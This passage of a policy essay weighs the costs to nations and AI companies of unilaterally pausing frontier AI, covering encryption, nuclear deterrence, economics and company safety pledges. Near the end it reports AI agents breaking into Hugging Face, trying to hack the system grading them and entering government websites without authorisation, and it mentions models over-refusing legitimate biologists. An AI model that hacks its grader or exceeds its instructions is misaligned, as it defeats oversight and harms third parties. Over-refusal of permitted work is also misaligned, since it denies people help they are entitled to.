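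Over longer periods, a country's military strength depends more on its industry than on its AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Fearon thinks the biggest advantage may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that a state's ability to do this probably depends more on its society and government than on AI. Six months without new frontier models would have little effect on a country's stock of ships, missiles and ammunition, but several years might leave it much weaker than a rival that used the time to automate its factories.

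Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, since attackers have to cross ground where better sensors can find them. But if one side could clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling the other's communications and sensors, he thinks it could gain a great advantage, at least briefly. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If it is, a lead of months could decide a conventional war, and a nation that had stopped would have good reason to worry.

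### Secrets and encryption

Intelligence agencies could use better AI to break the encryption protecting rivals' communications. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government in 2026 that their AI was progressing far faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute, according to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

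A state that secretly learned to break today's encryption could read its rivals' military and diplomatic messages. Even a two-month lead in AI might be enough. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for American codebreaking, warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to read once they can. Replacing encryption is also slow. A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to methods that should resist quantum computers, and until 2035 to finish. If a rival broke the older methods in 2028, it would have years of stored messages to read.

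The United States also got its warning from frontier research. According to Constantin, the companies' disclosures pushed the NSA to alert the public sooner than even the companies had expected. A country without such research might learn of a weakness only after a rival had exploited it. This seems a better argument for continuing than the cyberattack figures, although it supports keeping some research going more than it supports racing. The Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause their work on breaking encryption, even though a lead in that area looks especially valuable. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It is unclear whether all of the laboratories complied with the request.

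A nation can replace its encryption without having the best AI model, but it needs to know which methods are safe. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic has published research on a possible attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that some of the new standards use. The company says the research has no practical consequences for today's systems but lowers long-term confidence in lattice methods. A nation that had stopped frontier work would have to rely on others to find and disclose the next problem of this kind.

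### Dependence on a rival's models

If a nation's companies and ministries relied on a rival's AI, the rival could threaten to withdraw it or restrict its use. Anthropic considers global distribution one of the main fronts of the competition, and worries that cheap, subsidised Chinese AI could spread worldwide even if American models stayed more capable.

Such threats are credible because the United States already uses export controls to deny China many of the best AI chips. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that getting those chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. Anthropic suspended two models to comply with the controls, which shows how quickly a government can make a model unavailable.

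But dependence on a rival's models would probably take years to develop. Customers of American companies would have little reason to switch immediately after an American pause, since their existing models would still work. They would leave gradually, as better or cheaper Chinese models came out. Even then, a supplier has little power over people who can run a downloaded open-weight model themselves. That protection may not last, since Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary.

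Most countries already depend on foreign frontier models, so a decision not to build their own would change little. The United States and China have more to lose, because each could go from supplying AI to depending on it.

### A lead that compounds

If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a very large one. Anthropic describes a loop in which more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, those experiments lead to better algorithms, and better models do more of the work of building their successors. If this loop ran fast enough, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals.

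The loop could be dangerous even if the leader stayed the same number of months ahead. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. Models improve by one level a year until AI takes over most of the research, and by one level a month after that. At first the leader is half a level ahead. By the time AI takes over most of the follower's research, the leader is six levels ahead, although its lead is still six months. A country that had stopped would by then be falling another level behind every month. The numbers are made up, but they show how a gap that seems harmless today could become dangerous.

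Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would dominate others. AI may improve gradually, so a one-step lead may not be enough to overpower rivals. For example, an AI at capability level 30 might overpower rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. A large lead could be hard to build, because each advance may take more compute and data than the last, while rivals can copy those advances with fewer resources through distillation. Rivals could also steal the model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level can stop a well-resourced state, AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3. A rival that feared defeat might sabotage the leader's data centres. The leader can dominate others only if it controls its own AI, and a very rapid increase in capability would make loss of control more likely.

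The best reply is that the loop might overcome these obstacles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI could keep finding more efficient algorithms, which might let the leader avoid the rising costs of compute and data. They also accept that AI might help companies secure their systems. And a stolen model would be worth less if its successor arrived a month later, especially to a thief with less compute. The point about control is harder to answer, but a nation that has stopped can take little comfort from it, since an escaped AI system could harm that nation too.

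Even Anthropic gives the doubters some support. It cautions against the word "race" because there may be no finish line at which one side conclusively wins, and it expects an ongoing contest for advantage. If so, a country that paused for a year would lose ground but might recover it later.

To reflect their doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for stopping together. They also lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. With these numbers, neither state gains by abandoning a joint stop. But if the rival races, a state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping, so the argument against stopping alone still holds.

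But that 0 now looks too low. If the winner probably couldn't dominate anyone, losing would also be less disastrous, so the payoff for stopping alone should rise. If it rose above 1, stopping would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

To conquer a nuclear-armed state, an attacker would have to prevent nuclear retaliation. Fearon considers two ways AI might make this possible: destroying the other side's weapons in a surprise attack, or intercepting them after launch.

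A surprise attack would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or moving submarines to places enemy navies can't reach, such as Lake Superior for the United States or Lake Baikal for Russia.

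A cyber attack on the systems that carry launch orders would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon recommends protecting these systems by isolating them from other networks and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The discoveries of 2026 cast some doubt on the encryption, but no amount of computing power can break a truly random code that its users keep secret and never reuse.

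A perfect missile defence looks even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys are cheap, and a state can deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, by smuggling small ones into enemy cities or sending them to ports by underwater drone. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he considers large-scale mind control fanciful.

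Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. A state might need years to build new submarines or hide its weapons better, and a sudden advance in AI could leave it vulnerable in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that a rival could find a state's warheads and submarines might undermine deterrence. Fearon accepts that such fears could cause costly arms racing and make a crisis more dangerous. But he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough benefit in one to risk retaliation.

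North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its small nuclear arsenal makes it fairly secure against invasion. The United States, with far larger forces, hasn't pressured it into giving up those weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that stopped developing AI would also be very hard to conquer, even if its rival became much richer and better armed.

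Nuclear weapons don't protect everything, though. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its conventional strength. A country would accept a high risk of nuclear war to ensure its own survival, but probably not to keep every disputed island, and it could hardly threaten nuclear war over a stolen database. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to hope that an ally would take the risk for them.

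Fearon worries less about conquest than about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Deterrence is also of little use against this danger. A lead over China would not remove it, and stopping alone would not either, because terrorists could use models from other countries.

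## What would stopping alone cost a nation's economy?

The commercial argument against stopping alone starts with foreign customers, who could buy better AI elsewhere even if a nuclear arsenal protected the nation's territory. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies didn't, businesses would eventually find the Chinese models better and switch. American companies would sell fewer subscriptions and less cloud computing. Investors and researchers would move to wherever frontier work continued, and some American data centres would stand idle. As more developers built their products on Chinese models, those models would become the default, and Chinese companies would gain influence over technical standards.

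### How much money is at stake

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a Chinese technology news report, divides this into $1.3 trillion in lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Some of the money isn't for data centres, since Meta's total, for example, includes consumer hardware. Some of Meta's leases also run for 30 years, so the $3 trillion isn't comparable to a single year's GDP.

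In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that the United States will invest about $10.3 trillion in AI data centres and their equipment between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its canal, railway or electrification booms.

So far, though, the spending has done much less for the American economy than one would expect from these numbers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the spending. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. But Furman assumes that companies imported about three-quarters of this, mostly computers, and imports don't add to GDP. He finds that the buildout raised GDP by only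 about 0.3 per cent. Including the stock market boom that came with it brings the total to about 0.6 per cent, or roughly $200 billion a year.

People still cite an older and much more dramatic figure. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Even then, Furman said the economy would still have grown without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other sectors might have made up about half the difference.

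Furman's simulation suggests that if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would hurt but be nothing like a recession. He stresses that this is only one model, and I expect a sudden government halt would be more damaging than a gradual decline.

Companies increasingly finance data centres through private credit, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements add debt and make it harder to see who would bear the losses.

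### What a halt would end

A halt to frontier development would not necessarily end the boom, because existing models would stay on sale and companies already lack the chips to meet demand. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that Anthropic had limited customers' use of its Claude models at peak hours, and that Google's chief executive had described his company as "supply constrained". The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, had risen, although computing power normally gets cheaper every year. After a halt, companies could use the chips reserved for training to serve more customers, so their sales might grow for a while.

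Data centres would become stranded if demand for the existing models then fell, or if companies had built far more training capacity than they could use for anything else. The companies would find it hard to get out of their leases. The five companies have promised about $1.09 trillion in rent for sites that aren't yet available, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). Oracle's share is $260 billion, mostly on leases of 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that its customers' contracts may not last as long as its leases.

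A moratorium on data centres, like the one Sanders proposed, would instead end the construction work immediately but make existing data centres scarcer and probably more profitable.

Share prices would probably react fastest, because they reflect the profits investors expect from future models. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and Furman estimates that the stock market contributes about as much to GDP as the buildout does. A halt could therefore remove much of the boom's effect on GDP even if the data centres stayed busy.

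Researchers might leave too. As American chip controls tightened in late 2026, a Shanghai investor warned that talent could follow computing power out of China, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An American halt could push researchers toward China instead. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that a growing number stay there to work. The United States could still offer its AI computing power, roughly 16 times China's, to people working on safety or on making existing models more reliable. But some researchers want to build the most capable systems, and a country that forbade this would struggle to keep them or win them back later.

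### Where the lost revenue would go

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined two ways the United States might slow down: restricting inputs such as compute, and making companies hold back new models for longer. It concluded that American companies would lose revenue, but that this revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies. Some of it would disappear, because a customer who would have paid more for a better model might keep using the old one.

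Chinese companies would also struggle to serve a surge of new customers. In November 2026 Washington announced that data centres abroad would need an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Tencent's president has admitted that the company will train its models more slowly, and Alibaba's chief executive has said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These companies cannot easily solve the problem by spending more. Kyle Chan told a House committee on China in written testimony that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

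Most Chinese developers give their best models away, which makes it hard to earn money from them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But because they earn so little, their income would roughly double if a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue moved to them. The extra revenue could decide whether smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot survive, since they make no profit and depend on raising new funds.

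The worry that foreign models will become the default is better founded, because Chinese models can become widely used even if they earn little. By July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*. Developers chose them for their lower prices, although American models were more capable at the time. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most large businesses do, so these figures may exaggerate the trend. And when an American company runs a downloaded Chinese model on an American cloud service, the payment for computing stays in the United States.

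A halt would remove the main reason to pay more for an American model. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which Western companies retreat to premium markets and government contracts after a crash, and Chinese suppliers win over developing economies with cheaper models, much as they did with mobile phones. A long American halt could have a similar result.

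Influence over technical standards would probably depend on how widely models are used rather than how much revenue they bring in. Developers design their products around the models they use most, so the makers of those models can shape common formats and tools even if they earn nothing from the models. But this influence would take years to pass to other makers.

### Who gains from a new technology

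Lost revenue is also a poor measure of what a nation would lose, because inventors keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business since the Second World War had captured about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit from their innovations. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he based this figure on an estimate that they keep about 7 per cent at first and that their share then shrinks. Nearly all the rest goes to other people, mainly through lower prices and better products.

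Suppose a new model creates $100 billion of value and a quarter of its users live in the country where it was built. If Nordhaus's average applied, the developers would keep $2.2 billion and the country's users would get about $24.5 billion. If a foreign company had built the same model and sold it on the same terms, the country would have gained only about 8 per cent less.

AI companies might keep a much larger share than this if a few of them dominate the market, or if their systems replace workers and the companies collect money that used to go to wages. Investors seem to expect a larger share, but they have been wrong before. Nordhaus calculated that the $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those companies could keep 90 per cent of the benefits they created.

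The example also assumes that somebody still builds the model on the same schedule. If the leader's halt delayed the technology everywhere, its own users would have to wait too, and this could be the largest cost. Suppose better models would have added one percentage point a year to American growth. After a three-year halt, the economy would be about 3 per cent smaller than it could have been, a loss of roughly $1 trillion a year. That is five times the boost that Furman attributes to the AI boom so far.

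Nobody knows whether one percentage point is realistic. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimates. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more sceptical. It cites a Federal Reserve measure of productivity that excludes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026. So the case for a large economic loss depends mostly on what future models might do.

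Existing models could probably do much more for the economy than they do now. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on how widely a country adopts a technology than on whether that country invented it. If he is right, a country could stop frontier development and still gain on its rivals by getting existing models into more factories, hospitals and offices. China may be taking a similar approach. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's while putting them into robots, drones and other products sooner.

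It is less clear that the strategy is working. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many accounts of China's advantages in AI mistake ambitions for achievements. Adoption is also a limited substitute for invention, since a country that spreads old models widely could still fall behind if new ones can do work the old ones can't.

### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

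People sometimes cite Italy as evidence of what restricting AI costs. On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Several research groups compared changes in Italy with those in similar European countries over the same period, and treated the difference as the effect of the ban.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian software developers fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. They used data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and measured output by releases, the finished versions of a program that others can download. Only about 2.4 per cent of the developers in the affected group released anything on a typical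 day. However, their total activity didn't fall significantly, and releases recovered within days.

The same researchers later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no significant effect on overall output, but Italian developers became about a third less likely to close an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day. Less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had struggled to spot its mistakes or it had distracted them.

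A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4 per cent, and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. Four weeks without the tool is a better test than four days, so 6.4 per cent is probably the more useful estimate, although more contributions don't always mean better software.

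Investors reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the shares of Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. A month without a chatbot could hardly have reduced a company's long-term value by that much, so investors may have feared that the ban would last or that stricter rules would follow. If so, the figure reflects their expectations more than lost output.

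All of these studies measure the loss of access to a model, but a nation that stopped frontier development would keep the models it had. The Italian evidence is therefore more relevant to countries that depend on foreign suppliers than to a leading AI nation deciding whether to stop. The loss the studies measure was also mild, because ChatGPT was only four months old, Italians could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and many got around the ban with software that disguised their location. Losing every advanced model today would surely cost far more.

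### Nations that have no frontier companies

Most countries, including Italy, have no leading AI developers to stop, so they can't withdraw from the race as the United States or China could. They have to decide how much to adopt foreign models and how far to depend on the companies and governments that control them. If inventors keep only a small share of the benefits, adopting foreign models is worthwhile for as long as they remain available.

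Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, recounts that export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its launch. Even users in Canada, a close American ally, lost access.

Downloaded open-weight models give a country some protection against being cut off by Washington, and it doesn't need to train a frontier model to have an AI industry. The founder of a Chinese education technology company told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that very few companies making AI applications train their own models, and that those that do don't need very high-end computing power. But many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, so relying on them may make a country more dependent on China for future versions. An American halt would add to the pressure to rely on Chinese models. A Canadian business could keep using the American models it already had, but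 its next upgrade might have to come from China.

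## Why do AI companies rarely slow down alone?

A company that slows down alone can lose its lead faster than a country can, because its closest rivals are usually in the same country. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind. If the leading company were three months ahead of the next one, a six-week halt would use up nearly half of its lead. If all the American companies halted together for six weeks and China was six months behind, they would use up less than a quarter of theirs.

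### What a slower company could lose

Customers can switch between American suppliers without taking on the risks of a Chinese one, and they don't always reward caution. To avoid helping anyone make a biological weapon, Anthropic's models refuse so many questions that they also turn away legitimate biologists, and competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. Amodei described this problem in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei says Anthropic has also lost significant short-term business by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

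Investors expect speed too. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude models helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which makes sense only if later models earn far more than today's. Shareholders can't easily force the company to go faster, because an independent trust can elect most of its board even after the sale, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money for chips.

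A slower company might also lose researchers who want to work on the most capable models, but some researchers leave over safety concerns. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two of his colleagues publicly agreed, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Caution can also help with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it.

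Amodei's main commercial argument for staying in front is what he calls a "race to the top". A careful company shows that a safety practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to copy it. He believes a company has more influence over the others when it leads. Anthropic once put this as "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin includes that comment in his list of complaints, and Amodei agrees the company could have handled it better.

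Amodei acknowledges a drawback to the argument, which is that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. He also concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to settle for second or joint first place, especially since he thinks its safety practices would be far from adequate even if everybody copied them. Nobody has measured whether the practices that rivals copied from Anthropic reduced the danger more than Anthropic's progress increased it.

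### How rivals got into the safety policies

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs before release. The company announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

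The reasoning is that OpenAI protects few people by withholding a dangerous capability that anyone can already get from a rival. But the clause lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, since a second poorly guarded model could add a lot of harm if it were more capable or more widely used than the first. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

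Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause whatever its rivals did. Exame reports that Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in the policy's third version, published in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Amodei has since defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

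In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a leader that is careful alone may raise or lower the risk of disaster, so the model only partly supports Anthropic's argument. Anthropic's old commitment was also meant to bind the company against its own future temptations, a purpose that the new reasoning does not account for. Anthropic gave up the commitment when competition was fiercest, which was when it was always going to be hardest to keep.

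### The statement against Anthropic

The best-known criticism came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The center organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow.

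The dispute centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that Anthropic has advanced this more aggressively than any other company by concentrating on coding ability, and used its progress to attract investors. Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, said Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

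Anthropic did drop the pause commitment, and it did present faster development as an advantage to investors. The lobbying charge is more disputed. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one that passed.

The statement is much less useful as a guide to what Anthropic should do instead. Its signatories include Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. They agree that Anthropic shouldn't call itself safe, but they would give it opposite advice about how fast to develop AI. The statement also doesn't address whether AI would be safer if Anthropic fell behind and OpenAI or Google took its place, the question Amodei's theory is meant to answer.

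### Two companies that held models back

Despite these pressures, both companies have delayed models on their own. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, after building stronger safeguards against cyber attacks. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work.

Amodei told Calvin that it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone, and that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. He gave no figure for lost revenue. The loss may have been smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic was already limiting use at peak hours that spring and would have struggled to serve many more customers. The restriction applied to outsiders, so it would have hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research.

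OpenAI's delays affected research more directly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring system alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

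In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. A week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

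OpenAI hasn't published the cost of shelving the model, though in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September training pause came at a real competitive cost. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers probably waited weeks rather than years for something better. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra used so much computing power. A company loses less by delaying its next product when it can't serve all its customers.

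These cases disprove the claim that a company can never slow down alone. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had attacked another company, when continuing would have been risky for its business as well as for everyone else. Anthropic's decision on Mythos is better evidence of voluntary restraint because it came before any comparable disaster.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains why he had rejected the idea in 2023. He hadn't seen what companies would do with the extra time, an objection Shyam Sankar also raised at the Senate hearing that year. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on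 bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the urgency. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents pursued targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and others had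 had similar but milder incidents.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices during training as well as at release. Banks sometimes have supervisors from their regulators working inside them in the same way.
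2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. This step doesn't slow anything down by itself, but it could make later promises more believable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing more easily when they can't hide new capabilities from each other. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators, but Zvi reports that neither it nor OpenAI has given them an employee's full access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

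The other leaders replied within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, disagreed, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

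### Do companies need permission?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, replied that no company needs permission to slow down. He is right about a company acting alone, since no law requires Anthropic to train its next model on schedule. If Amodei thought the danger was as urgent as he wrote, he could have announced a delay that day.

AI companies that agree to slow down together might break antitrust law. American courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as typical of a cartel, and a promise to release better models more slowly could look like one. A good motive may not be enough of a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Common testing standards are probably easier to defend, since many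 industries have them, but a standard that determines when a company may train its next model comes close to a limit on output. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, or make them unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every company.

The law also has a useful role here, because a joint slowdown could protect the companies that were ahead when it began. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing. Analysts told the Associated Press that calls for caution could also help Anthropic and OpenAI with investors and lawmakers (Los Angeles Times,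 *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). These interests don't mean the danger is invented, but they are a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits.

As Sacks's retort also shows, most of the companies' leaders wanted everyone to slow down together, so that none of them would lose ground. No company would have to stop until the others agreed. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, perhaps the day before, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

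### What Anthropic then did alone

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic slowed part of its work without waiting for its rivals. In the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

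Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Mathur adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

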